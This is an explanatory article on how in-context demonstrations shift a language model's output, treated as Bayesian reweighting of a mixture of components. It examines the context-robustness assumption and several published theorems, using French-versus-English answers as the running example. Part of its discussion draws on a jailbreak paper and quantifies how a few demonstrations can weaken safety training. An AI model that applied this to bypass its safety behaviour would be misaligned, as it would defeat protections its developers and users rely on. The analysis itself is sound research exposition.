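# In-context demonstrations as a steering signal, and the assumption that each underlying output distribution ignores earlier context

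## How earlier text changes a language model's answer

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT write by repeatedly picking a token from those probabilities. People often put one or more worked examples, called demonstrations, before their question, each consisting of a request and its answer. Demonstrations change how the model answers, sometimes sharply, without changing the model itself. One family of theories explains this by treating the model as a blend of several fixed ways of answering, with the demonstrations shifting the proportions of the blend. These theories assume that each of these ways, taken alone, would treat a question the same regardless of the text before it.

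### The same question after different text

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model as a language together with a probability measure, which assigns every finite sequence of words a probability of occurring as a passage. The conditional probability that "sat" comes after "the cat" is the probability of "the cat sat" divided by the probability of "the cat". The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last token. A high probability means that an answer is typical, not necessarily that it is correct.

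Here, the query is the final request in a prompt, and the prefix is everything before it. The model draws its answer from P(answer | prefix, query), the probability of each answer given both. Testing the model on the query alone measures P(answer | query) instead. The two need not be equal, and in practice they often differ. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that a non-negligible share of them got a different kind of answer in different conversations. Random sampling could cause some of this inconsistency, but sampling alone does not obviously explain why it was generally higher in conversations that kept to one topic, where one would expect answers to agree more.

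Demonstrations are the best-studied kind of prefix. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, between 10 and 100 of them at a time and called what followed in-context learning. The weights, the numbers that training sets, did not move. On a set of trivia questions GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The scores are history, but the technique is not. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current Claude models, lists examples among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of the output, and recommends varied ones so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. (Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, needs access to the model's insides. Demonstrations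 need only text.)

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses "in-context learning" more broadly, for any case in which earlier text non-trivially improves the prediction of later text. This includes following instructions and much of ordinary reading.

"Learning" may be too strong a word for what happens in context. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its demonstrations or recognised one from its training. Later work has tried to separate the two. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes findings that models can recognise a task from demonstrations even when the answers shown are not the true ones, and that learning a new mapping from inputs to answers is a separate ability. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning. The blend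 theory is the Bayesian account, and it explains in-context learning mostly as recognition.

### A model that rarely answers in French

Suppose a model nearly always answers in English and rarely in French, whatever language the question is in. If someone gives it a few question-and-answer pairs in French and then a query, how likely is it to answer in French?

The theory describes the model with two components, each a complete output distribution. Component A mostly answers in French, and component B mostly in English. The model is their weighted sum, which statisticians call a mixture:

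P(text) = λ · A(text) + (1 − λ) · B(text)

Here λ is the mixture weight of component A before the model has read any prompt. Let λ be 0.01, and suppose that A answers in French with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.02. The whole model then answers in French with probability 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, just under 3%. The mixture describes the model's output probabilities, and it can be accurate even if the network has no separate parts corresponding to A and B.

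Bayes' rule gives the new weights after an observation. Multiply each component's weight by the probability that the component gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. After a single demonstration with a French answer, A has 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and B has 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. A's share of the total is 0.009 / 0.0288, or about 31%. One example has taken the French component from one chance in a hundred to nearly one in three. (The calculation takes its evidence from the answers alone, which supposes that A and B give the questions themselves the same probability.)

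Log odds make it easier to repeat this calculation for every demonstration. At the start, the odds of A against B are 1 to 99, and each French answer multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −4.60, and each French answer adds 3.81. An English answer would subtract 2.28, since ln(0.10 / 0.98) = −2.28.

| French demonstrations | Log odds of A against B | Weight of A | Probability of a French answer |
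|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1 | −0.79 | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 3.02 | 95.3% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 6.82 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

All three demonstrations add the same amount of evidence, but the second raises the chance of a French answer by 56 percentage points and the third by only 4. Further demonstrations cannot raise the chance above 90%, because component A answers in French 90% of the time.

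The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(A‖B), is the average amount that a demonstration's answer adds to the log odds of A over B when the answers come from A. Nine in ten of A's answers are in French and add 3.81, while the tenth is in English and subtracts 2.28, so the average is 0.90 × 3.81 − 0.10 × 2.28, or about 3.20. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. It also depends on the order of A and B. Answers drawn from B favour B by 2.16 on average, since an English answer is less surprising under A than a French one is under B.

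### Choosing a component or changing it

The table rests on a choice that is easy to miss. A's rate of French answers was 0.90 before the first demonstration and still 0.90 after the third. Without that restriction, the model's answer to a query is

P(answer | prefix, query) = w_A · A(answer | prefix, query) + w_B · B(answer | prefix, query)

where w_A and w_B are the weights once the model has read the prompt. The prefix appears in two places on the right. It can affect the weights, and it can affect the answers within a component.

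Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the same split but use a family of components, which they call concepts, instead of two. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The concept is the pattern of a short biography, in which a nationality follows a name. As examples are added, the weight concentrates on that concept, and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word. Their theorem gives conditions under which the most likely answer converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows.

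In the French example, reweighting the components and changing one of them can produce the same share of French answers. Suppose that after two demonstrations the model answers in French 86% of the time. A's weight may have risen to 95% while both components stayed the same. Or the weights may have stayed the same while B, the English component, began answering in French 86% of the time because it had just read some French. Counting French answers to one query cannot distinguish these explanations, but other measurements may. If A also tends to write shorter answers than B, reweighting predicts that answers will get shorter by a calculable amount as the share of French rises. A change inside B need not affect length. Reweighting these two components also has a ceiling below 99% French, so it could not fully explain a model that reached 99% after enough demonstrations.

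Under the context-robustness assumption, a prefix can change only the weight each component gets. Within each component, the answer to a query has the same distribution with or without the prefix. The next section gives the formal version of the assumption and the theorem built on it.

A model can respond to earlier context even if each of its components ignores it. Both components in the table are perfectly context-robust, yet the model made from them goes from 3% French to 90% after three demonstrations. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) makes the same point about a looser version of the assumption, in which successive passages are only approximately independent within a component. Those passages need not be approximately independent in the mixture, so the demonstrations can still "reweight the prior".

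Coin flips show the same effect in isolation. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained small networks on sequences of coin flips. When every sequence came from the same biased coin, earlier flips carried no information about later ones, so there was nothing to learn in context. They then drew a coin for each sequence from a collection with different biases. Each coin's flips still didn't depend on its earlier ones, but the early flips now helped to show which coin was in use. The networks' predictions improved along the sequence, closely matching the curve derived beforehand from theory. On a fair coin, the predictions got worse at first, because the first head or tail counts as evidence for a biased coin and only later flips correct the mistake.

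Networks can learn to reweight when their training data really is a mixture. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) supports this with an experiment on a harder problem. Half of the training tasks were linear regressions, and the other half first passed each input through a nonlinear function. With enough training, the network's predictions matched the exact Bayesian answer almost perfectly.

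That second experiment also shows that the word "component" is ambiguous, because two descriptions fit the same network. If "linear regression" is one component, the examples in the prompt change what it predicts by revealing the slope of the line. But if each possible slope is its own component, the examples leave every component unchanged and only shift weight among them. With enough components, reweighting can reproduce much of what looks like learning something new, so the theory makes sharp predictions only when the components are few and specified in advance.

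### Language switching in real models

Whether a mixture of two components describes commercial language models is an empirical question, because nobody built them that way. The choice of answer language is a reasonable test, because it is a real-world case of the French and English example.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often every line of a response was in the user's language. For Command R, a 2024 model from the company Cohere, the figure was 98.6% without demonstrations and 68.3% with one demonstration in a different language. Reweighting predicts a drop. But for the base version of the same model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, five demonstrations in other languages raised the figure from 86.2% to 99.0%. This may be because a demonstration is evidence about more than which language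 to use. The base model often translated requests instead of answering them, and the demonstrations showed requests being answered, each in its own language. A mixture of two components that differ only in language cannot represent this effect.

Newer results fit the simple mixture model less well. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave small open models a question, four demonstrations and some reference passages, and varied only the language of the passages. When Chinese was the intended language, switching the passages from Chinese to English reduced the share of answers in Chinese from 92.0% to 68.4%. Reweighting could explain that drop. It is harder to explain the results with Arabic or Russian passages, where answers that left the intended language were mostly in English, although nothing obvious in the prompt favoured English.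 When Russian was the intended language, adding four Russian demonstrations also lowered the share of Russian answers, from 99.1% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that demonstrations lead to longer reasoning, and they observed that drift often begins partway through an answer that started in the right language. One could add an English-reasoning component to the mixture and assume that demonstrations favour it. That might be right, but the component would be added after seeing the result.

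*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the probabilities of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open model, at points where a token from the wrong language was in contention. The wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. Both languages therefore appear in one output distribution, much as they would in a mixture. But the distribution would look the same at that point if a single component's own probabilities had become more evenly split between the languages.

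Given the components, their starting weights and the text of the demonstrations, we would like to know when reweighting the components by Bayes' rule is enough to predict a model's answer to the next query, and when the demonstrations have also changed the answers within a component.

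## The two-distribution model and its assumptions

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, give conditions under which reweighting is enough. They prove that, under these conditions, a mixture of two components answers a query almost exactly as one of the two would alone after enough demonstrations. They studied safety training and found that a few demonstrations could either weaken or reinforce its effects in models from 2023. The theorem does not depend on what the answers are about, so the components can still be called A and B, with French and English answers as the example.

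### A mixture of whole texts

This section starts from the previous section's mixture, P(text) = λ · A(text) + (1 − λ) · B(text), where "text" means the whole sequence of requests and answers, from the first token to the last. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used the same mixture slightly earlier, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, and they point out that it is a mixture over whole sequences and not over single responses. It is as if the model picks a component once, at the start, and that component generates the whole text, so early answers are evidence about which component was picked. If the model instead picked a component afresh for every answer, taking A with probability λ each time, ninety-nine French answers in a row would provide no evidence about the hundredth.

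For a prefix p, a query x and an answer y, the previous section's formula for the model's answer becomes the first line below, and the second gives A's weight, w, in full:

P(y | p, x) = w · A(y | p, x) + (1 − w) · B(y | p, x)

w = λ · A(p, x) / (λ · A(p, x) + (1 − λ) · B(p, x))

A(p, x) is the probability that component A gives to the entire prompt. Both lines are exact for any mixture. A(p, x) and B(p, x) affect w only through their ratio, so it doesn't matter that a long prompt is very improbable under both components. If A gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and B gives it 10⁻⁶³, the prompt favours A by a factor of 1,000.

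So far the model assumes almost nothing, since any distribution is a mixture of itself with itself. Wolf and colleagues give a more natural decomposition. A language model learns from many sources of text, which we can treat as components. Sorting these components into two groups and averaging within each group always gives a valid mixture of two distributions.

However, this sorting can destroy context-robustness. Suppose group A contains formal French and casual French, neither of which depends on earlier text. A prefix in casual French shifts weight towards the casual member, so the group's answers become more casual even though neither member has changed. Strictly, then, two context-robust components can replace many only if the members of each group give the same answers.

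### What the theorem assumes

Wei and colleagues add three assumptions to the mixture. The request-independence assumption is that both components give any request the same probability:

A(x) = B(x)

If both components give a request the same probability, only the answer carries evidence about which component produced the text. The proof requires this equality for every request in the prompt, including those that follow earlier demonstrations. The assumption is most plausible when the components differ only in how they respond. It looks doubtful for French and English, because French answers in ordinary text mostly follow French questions, so a question in French would already favour A, the French component. It would be more reasonable if all the questions were in English and only the language of the answers varied.

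In symbols, the context-robustness assumption is:

A(y | p, x) = A(y | x) and B(y | p, x) = B(y | x)

Substituting these into the exact formula gives the equation at the centre of the theory:

P(y | p, x) = w · A(y | x) + (1 − w) · B(y | x)

For a given query, the right-hand side is now a weighted sum of two fixed distributions, and a prefix of any length or content can change only the weight w. Suppose that A answers a certain query in French 90% of the time and in under twenty words 60% of the time, while for B the figures are 2% and 30%. If a prefix brings the French share to 46%, halfway between the two components, it must also bring the share of short answers to 45%. A prefix that produced 46% French and 80% short answers would refute the two-distribution model for that pair of components.

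*Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) makes the same assumption in different terms: given the query and the hidden variable that identifies the task, the answer is independent of the demonstrations. It justifies this on the grounds that the test example and the demonstrations are separate random samples. That is a good reason to think the *correct* answer is independent of the demonstrations, since drawing different examples would not change it. It is a weaker reason to think the network's answer is independent of them, because the network learned from documents in which neighbouring passages are usually related. As Wies and colleagues note, a string of independent examples differs from the text a model sees in training. Applying the justification to the network requires the further assumption that the network's probabilities match those of the process that produced the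 examples.

Distinguishability is the assumption that demonstrations carry a minimum amount of evidence. Let y* be the answer to x that has the highest probability under A. Then, for some Δ greater than zero:

ln( A(y* | x) / B(y* | x) ) ≥ Δ

Each demonstration that shows such an answer adds at least Δ to the log odds of A against B. With Δ = 2, the answer is at least e² (about 7.4) times as probable under A as under B. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the token log ratios. An answer of 100 tokens that favours A by only 0.02 per token therefore has a log ratio of 2, so a long demonstration can be informative even when no single token is strong evidence for either component.

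This assumption is stricter than it may look because it concerns the most likely answer. For example, when asked for two plus two, both components might output "4" with probability 0.80. Component A otherwise outputs "quatre", while B outputs "four" with probability 0.19 and "quatre" with probability 0.01. The log ratio for "4" is zero, so a demonstration showing "4" provides no evidence for either component, even though the two distributions differ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio over all of A's answers, is 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 0.60.

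*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses the average instead of the minimum. It assumes that demonstrations are random draws from the true task, so by the law of large numbers the average evidence per demonstration converges to the divergence between the true task and each rival. This approach handles the arithmetic question because "quatre" will eventually appear, but its result describes only the long run. The first few demonstrations may all read "4" and not help, whereas Wei and colleagues' assumption guarantees that every demonstration helps.

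### The theorem and its proof

Let the prefix p consist of k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), in which every answer is A's likeliest. To compare behaviours, give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. If French answers score 1 and all others score 0, the average score is the probability of answering in French. Write S_P(p, x) for the mixture's average score on the query after the prefix, and S_A(x) for component A's average score on the query alone. For any tolerance ε, the theorem guarantees that these differ by at most ε once

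k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

The proof begins with a lemma that compares the mixture and component A when both have read the same prompt:

|S_P(p, x) − S_A(p, x)| ≤ (2/λ) · B(p, x) / A(p, x)

The lemma follows from the exact formula for P(y | p, x) and requires none of the three assumptions. Subtracting A(y | p, x) from both sides leaves (1 − w) · (B(y | p, x) − A(y | p, x)) on the right. The mixture therefore differs from A in proportion to 1 − w, the weight it still gives to B. Over all possible answers, the absolute differences between A and B add up to at most 2, because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. The weight 1 − w is at most (1 − λ)/λ times the ratio B(p, x)/A(p, x). Replacing 1 − λ with 1 can only make the bound larger, and gives the lemma.

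The next step is to show that the ratio on the right shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. By the ordinary rules of probability, A's probability for the prompt is a product with one factor for each request and one for each answer:

A(p, x) = A(x₁) · A(y₁ | x₁) · A(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · A(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · … · A(x | p)

B(p, x) expands in the same way. When one divides the second product by the first, request-independence cancels all the factors for requests, including the one for the query. Context-robustness then removes the earlier text from the factors for answers. One ratio per demonstration is left:

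B(p, x) / A(p, x) = B(y₁ | x₁) / A(y₁ | x₁) · … · B(yₖ | xₖ) / A(yₖ | xₖ)

Distinguishability makes each of these ratios at most e^(−Δ), so the product is at most e^(−kΔ).

The lemma now bounds the distance from the mixture to S_A(p, x), which is A's behaviour after the prefix. The theorem is about S_A(x), A's behaviour on the query alone. Context-robustness makes the two equal, and so

|S_P(p, x) − S_A(x)| ≤ (2/λ) · e^(−kΔ)

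Setting the right-hand side to at most ε and taking logarithms gives the condition on k.

The published proof contains a misprint at about this point. One equation sets the mixture's average score with demonstrations equal to its average score without them. If that were true, demonstrations would have no effect on the average score and there would be nothing to prove. The argument instead requires the same equality for component A, which is context-robustness.

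### Two uses of one assumption

The proof uses context-robustness twice, and the two uses can fail in different ways. One use is to turn the prompt's likelihood ratio into a product of separate terms, which requires both components to ignore earlier text. If B instead begins to answer in French half the time after several French answers, the next French demonstration adds only ln(0.90 / 0.50), or 0.59, to the log odds of A, compared with 3.81 for the first. The theorem's count of demonstrations would then be too low. But as long as the log odds keep growing without limit, more demonstrations will still bring the mixture to A.

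The second use equates A's behaviour after the prefix with its behaviour on the query alone. If that is wrong, adding demonstrations does not fix the problem. Suppose the demonstrations all have very short answers, and this makes A produce very short answers too. The mixture still converges on A, perhaps even sooner, because A now gives each further short answer a higher probability. But it converges on A as altered by the prefix. Someone who had measured A on the query alone would correctly predict the language of the answers but get their length wrong, and more demonstrations might make the error worse.

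This second failure matters more for anyone who wants to use demonstrations to select a known behaviour, because it changes the resulting behaviour, while the first changes how many demonstrations are needed. Wies and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both use weaker assumptions about earlier text. Wolf and colleagues' bound is the same except that it has ln 4 in place of ln 2 and measures prompt length in sentences.

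### How many demonstrations

Take a component that starts with one thousandth of the weight, so λ = 0.001, and let Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05. The theorem requires

k ≥ ½ · (0.69 + 6.91 + 3.00) = 5.3

which means six demonstrations. If each one adds exactly 2 to the log odds, it is easy to calculate the exact weights and compare them with the bound.

| Demonstrations | Log odds of A against B | Weight of A | Largest possible gap from A | Theorem's bound on the gap |
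|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2,000 |
| 1 | −4.91 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 271 |
| 2 | −2.91 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 36.6 |
| 3 | −0.91 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 4.96 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3.09 | 0.96 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Five demonstrations are enough when scores run from 0 to 1. After the fifth, B keeps about 4% of the weight, and two scores can differ by at most 1, so the mixture's average score is within 0.043 of A's. The theorem requires six because of the factor of 2 in the lemma. Without that factor, the requirement would be 4.95, which rounds up to five. The factor is correct for scores that run from −1 to +1, as in Wolf and colleagues' paper. On that scale, the gap after five demonstrations could be as large as 0.087, and the sixth would be necessary.

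The bound exceeds 1 for the first three demonstrations, so it is uninformative there. Two demonstrations raise the exact weight of A from 0.1% to 5%, a change that an experimenter with a small sample could easily miss, and the next two raise it to 75%. If one or two demonstrations seem to have no effect, that is therefore poor evidence that five would have none.

The number of demonstrations needed depends much more on Δ than on λ. Cutting λ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises it from six to nine, while cutting Δ from 2 to 0.5 raises it from six to 22. In this model, making a component rarer does little to protect against demonstrations that favour it. Making its answers harder to tell from B's is more effective, because the number needed grows in inverse proportion to Δ.

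Applying the theory to a real model requires values for λ and Δ, which the model's answers to plain queries do not determine. The model in the previous section, with λ = 0.01 and a component B that answered in French 2% of the time, answered in French 2.88% of the time overall. A mixture with λ = 0.032, A still at 90%, and a B that never answers in French gives the same figure. After one French demonstration, the first model answers in French 29.5% of the time and the second 90%, because a single French answer rules out B in the second model. One therefore has to measure a model after at least some prefixes before using the theory to predict its behaviour after others.

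### The reverse direction

Demonstrations can also favour B, which already has most of the weight. Wei and colleagues claim that this direction takes fewer demonstrations, and the theorem at first appears to support this. Swapping the two components replaces ln(1/λ) with ln(1/(1 − λ)), which in the example is 0.001 instead of 6.91. Δ becomes the smallest amount by which B's most likely answers favour B. This may differ from the old Δ, but if we assume for simplicity that it is also 2, the requirement drops from 5.3 to 1.8, or from six demonstrations to two.

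But two demonstrations are still too many. With none, the model gives B 99.9% of the weight, and its average score on a plain query is within 0.001 of B's, which is inside the tolerance of 0.05. The model therefore predicts that zero demonstrations are needed, as it does whenever λ is smaller than ε.

The spurious two come from the step in the lemma that replaced 1 − λ by 1. When A is the target, this barely changes the bound, because 1 − λ is 0.999. When B is the target, the same step replaces λ by 1, which makes the bound a thousand times larger. Wolf and colleagues keep the original factor. With the components exchanged, their version bounds the gap at 2 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.002, before any demonstrations. The loosened version gives 2.002, so demonstrations appear to be needed to reduce the gap.

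Demonstrations can change the output very little on a plain query. In the French example, where λ is 0.01, one English demonstration lowers the chance of a French answer from 2.9% to 2.1%. Adding more cannot lower it below 2%, which is B's rate.

Wei and colleagues' experiments in this direction used queries altered to bring out the behaviour of A, and the theorem does not describe such queries. Under request-independence, the weight of A is λ after any query, whatever its wording. If an altered query does produce more A-like answers, there are two possible explanations within the mixture. The wording may be evidence for A, in which case request-independence is false. Or B may answer that query much as A would, in which case the theorem still holds but does not help, because demonstrations would bring the model closer to B's answers, which are A-like.

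The claim makes more sense if the query can carry evidence. Suppose that the wording of a query adds 8 to the log odds of A. Without demonstrations, the log odds are −6.91 + 8 = 1.09, and A has 75% of the weight. If each demonstration of B's behaviour subtracts 2, A's weight falls to 29% after one, 5.2% after two and 0.7% after three. Three demonstrations therefore bring the model within the tolerance of 0.05, whereas moving it from B to A on a plain query takes five. If Δ is equal in both directions, moving from A to B remains easier until the wording adds more than about 13.8, which is twice B's initial advantage in log odds. The claim may well be right for the queries in the experiments, but that depends on how much evidence their wording carries, which the theorem assumes to be zero.

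## Weaker forms of the assumption and what they cost

Real text nearly always depends on what came before it. A writer who has just finished a paragraph about Marie Curie is far more likely to mention her in the next one, whatever the language or style. The exact theorem in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* relies on context-robustness for both the evidence and the final behaviour, and it would be of little use if any such dependence invalidated it. Three other theories let each component depend on earlier text to some degree, but each loses part of the theorem's conclusion or needs other strong conditions.

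### Delimiters in a hidden Markov model

Xie and colleagues treat each component as a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of hidden states and emits a token from each. The probability of the next state depends only on the current one, so earlier text can affect later text only through the current state. The components share states but move between them with different probabilities.

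A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the demonstrations in the prompt. Only certain states emit the delimiter, and those states emit nothing else, so after a line break the component must be in one of them. If there is just one delimiter state, nothing before the break affects what follows it, and context-robustness holds exactly. If there are several, the earlier text still carries some information about which one the component is in. For a demonstration d that follows a delimiter,

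A(d | earlier text) = Σ A(d | h) · A(h | earlier text)

where the sum runs over the delimiter states h. The component is a small mixture in its own right, and earlier text can only reweight it. No prefix can push the probability of d above the largest A(d | h) or below the smallest. With some further limits on how readily a component enters each delimiter state, Xie and colleagues get an approximate factorisation:

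A(d₁, …, dₖ) ≈ f₁ · A(d₁) · … · fₖ · A(dₖ)

Each factor f stays between fixed limits, however many demonstrations there are. Exact independence would make them all equal to 1.

These factors can work against the evidence, so each demonstration has to carry enough evidence to outweigh them. For demonstrations of component A that are m tokens long, the condition for ruling out a rival B is

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₘ > ε_start + ε_delim

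KLⱼ is the average evidence for A over B in the j-th token, given the earlier tokens of the same demonstration. The term ε_start allows for the unnatural way a demonstration begins. It equals ln(1/s), where s is the smallest probability that A gives to any starting state. The term ε_delim allows for differences in how readily the components produce delimiters. Suppose that s is 0.05, and that A moves to any given delimiter state with probability at least 0.05 and B with probability at most 0.20. Suppose also that the same bounds apply to the probability of starting a text in a delimiter state. Then ε_start is 3.00 and ε_delim is 3 × ln 4, or 4.16. If each token provides 1 unit of evidence on average, a demonstration needs at least eight tokens to exceed their sum of 7.16.

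When this condition fails, adding demonstrations does not help, because each one adds error as well as evidence. Making them longer does help, since the errors stay fixed while the sum on the left grows. Xie and colleagues show that, under some extra assumptions, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m even when the condition fails. Components that are hard to tell apart also tend to give similar answers, so confusing them adds little error.

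The theory is less precise than the exact theorem because it gives no finite number of demonstrations and covers only the most likely answer. Even this weaker result holds only if the states in which demonstrations begin resemble the states that A would normally enter after a delimiter. The allowed difference is a quarter of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. If "Polish" has probability 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the gap is 0.50, so the two distributions over states must be within 0.125 of each other in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

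### Small networks trained on a known mixture

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC by drawing about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained small networks on this dataset and tested them on prompts with up to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. The correct answer was always the most likely one, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

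Removing parts of the setup was more informative. When the training data came from a single component, accuracy stayed flat as demonstrations were added. There were no other components to reweight, so this is the expected result if the component's best guess hardly depended on earlier demonstrations. Its probabilities may still have changed, since accuracy depends only on the top answer. Accuracy also failed to improve when the demonstrations came from components absent from the training data.

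Other results fall outside the theory, which assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of the longest length, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) reached 81% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%, although it predicted ordinary training documents slightly less well. This may be because a prompt made of unrelated demonstrations is very improbable under the training distribution, so handling such prompts badly barely increases a network's training loss. In another version of the dataset, with twelve components and more predictable text, accuracy fell with the first few demonstrations and then rose as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural structure of the prompt was distracting. Accuracy also varied with the order of the demonstrations,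 which the next section covers.

These were small networks from 2021, deliberately trained on a mixture, so the results are not evidence that a commercial model's components, if it has any, are nearly independent.

### A bounded factor

Wies and colleagues do away with hidden states and limit the dependence directly. Their approximate independence assumption applies to any two strings s₁ and s₂ with a line break between them. For some constant c₁ between 0 and 1, every component A must satisfy

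c₁ ≤ A(s₁, break) · A(s₂) / A(s₁, break, s₂) ≤ 1/c₁

Dividing through by the probability of the first string gives a form that is easier to read:

c₁ · A(s₂) ≤ A(s₂ | s₁, break) ≤ A(s₂) / c₁

Earlier text can therefore change the probability of a later string by at most a factor of 1/c₁ in either direction. If c₁ = 1, the strings are independent.

The inequality covers every pair of strings, so it is much stricter than the assumption Wies and colleagues call reasonable, that consecutive paragraphs within a component are not highly dependent. Suppose a component starts one paragraph in 100,000 with "Curie", but one in 1,000 when the previous paragraph was about Curie. That pair of strings alone forces c₁ down to 0.01.

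How small can c₁ be before the theory stops working? Their main theorem says that the model's top answer will, with high probability, match the component's after enough demonstrations. It requires the component's top answer to lead every other answer by a margin of at least

4 · (1 − c₁²)

A margin is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so c₁² must be at least 0.75 and c₁ at least 0.866. Earlier text can then raise the probability of a whole later string by at most about 15%, because 1/0.866 is 1.155. For a string of 100 tokens, that averages about 0.14% per token. Even this limit applies only if the component puts all its probability on one answer. If its top answer leads by 0.40, c₁ must be at least 0.95.

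The March 2023 preprint by Wies and colleagues has the same constant as the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The published version adds a lemma in an appendix that needs a margin of only 1 − c₁², so 0.866 is a limit of the main theorem and not of the approach. At c₁ = 0.866 a margin of 0.36 would do, although the lemma then guarantees the top answer a lead of only 0.05 after the demonstrations. (One line of the published proof has a wrong sign. A slightly tighter bound on the same quantities gives the stated result, so the error does no harm.)

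A prefix can change the top answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first. If c₁ is 0.866 and the component gives the top answer probability 0.60 on the query alone, a prefix could move that probability to anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.67.

The evidence requirement is harder to meet than the margin. The lemma about evidence requires the divergence between the demonstrated component and every other component to satisfy

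KL > 8 · ln(1 / (c₁ · c₂))

where c₂ is a lower bound on the probability of any token in any context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. A typical demonstration would then need to add more than 86 to the log odds, a factor of over 10³⁷. Components that differ so much would normally be distinguishable after a single demonstration. Dependence on earlier text contributes very little to this: lowering c₁ from 1 to 0.866 adds only 1.2 to the requirement. The rest is mainly the price of allowing for line breaks in unnatural places and for demonstrations with wrong answers, which the lemma also covers. (The main theorem states the condition without the 8, but its proof relies on the lemma, so the stricter version seems to be the one that applies.)

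Using narrower components, such as one for each subject a text might be about, can make them more independent of earlier context, but it also makes the lemma harder to satisfy. Once a component is about Curie, an earlier mention of her changes little. Splitting components lowers their starting weights, but this adds few demonstrations because the number required depends only on the logarithm of the weight. The difficulty is that narrow components resemble one another, and each must still differ from all the others by the same enormous amount.

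### Requiring only that the evidence continues

Wolf and colleagues drop independence altogether. They measure text in sentences and require that, for texts s of any length drawn from A,

average of KL( A(· | s) ‖ B(· | s) ) > β

Given everything before it, the next sentence must still provide evidence for A over B on average. A paragraph about Curie can make both components a thousand times more likely to mention her, as long as the next sentence still helps distinguish them.

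This is enough to replace the step in which the exact theorem multiplies separate likelihood ratios. By the chain rule of probability, the average log ratio for a text of n sentences is the sum of n of these conditional divergences, and so exceeds nβ. At least one text must reach the average. Wolf and colleagues conclude that there is a prefix of

(1/β) · (ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is within ε of A's. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.05 and β = 2 this comes to 5.6, or six sentences. The guarantee concerns a favourable text, and a typical text drawn from A may have to be longer.

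Dependence on earlier text can still make the required prompt much longer if each new sentence adds less evidence than the last. Wolf and colleagues note that they can relax the condition to let the divergence shrink with length as a power law. To see how much the rate matters in the same example, suppose that the first sentence adds 2 to the log odds and that the evidence from the n-th sentence falls as follows.

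| Evidence from the n-th sentence | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 2/√n | 13 |
| 2/n | 159 |
| 2/n² | No number is enough |

In the last row, the total evidence never exceeds 3.3, no matter how long the text is, but the formula requires 11.3. Repetitive demonstrations might limit the evidence in a similar way.

Because Wolf and colleagues let A depend on earlier context, their theorem brings the model close to A *given the prefix*, not to A on the query alone. To reach a definite conclusion, they assume that A's average score stays beyond some threshold after every possible prefix. In the French example, A would have to answer in French at least 90% of the time after any prefix, even an instruction to answer in English. A single prefix that made A switch to English would lower the threshold to almost zero. Where the assumption holds, it gives only a lower limit, so the theorem is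 consistent with the model answering in French 90% of the time or always.

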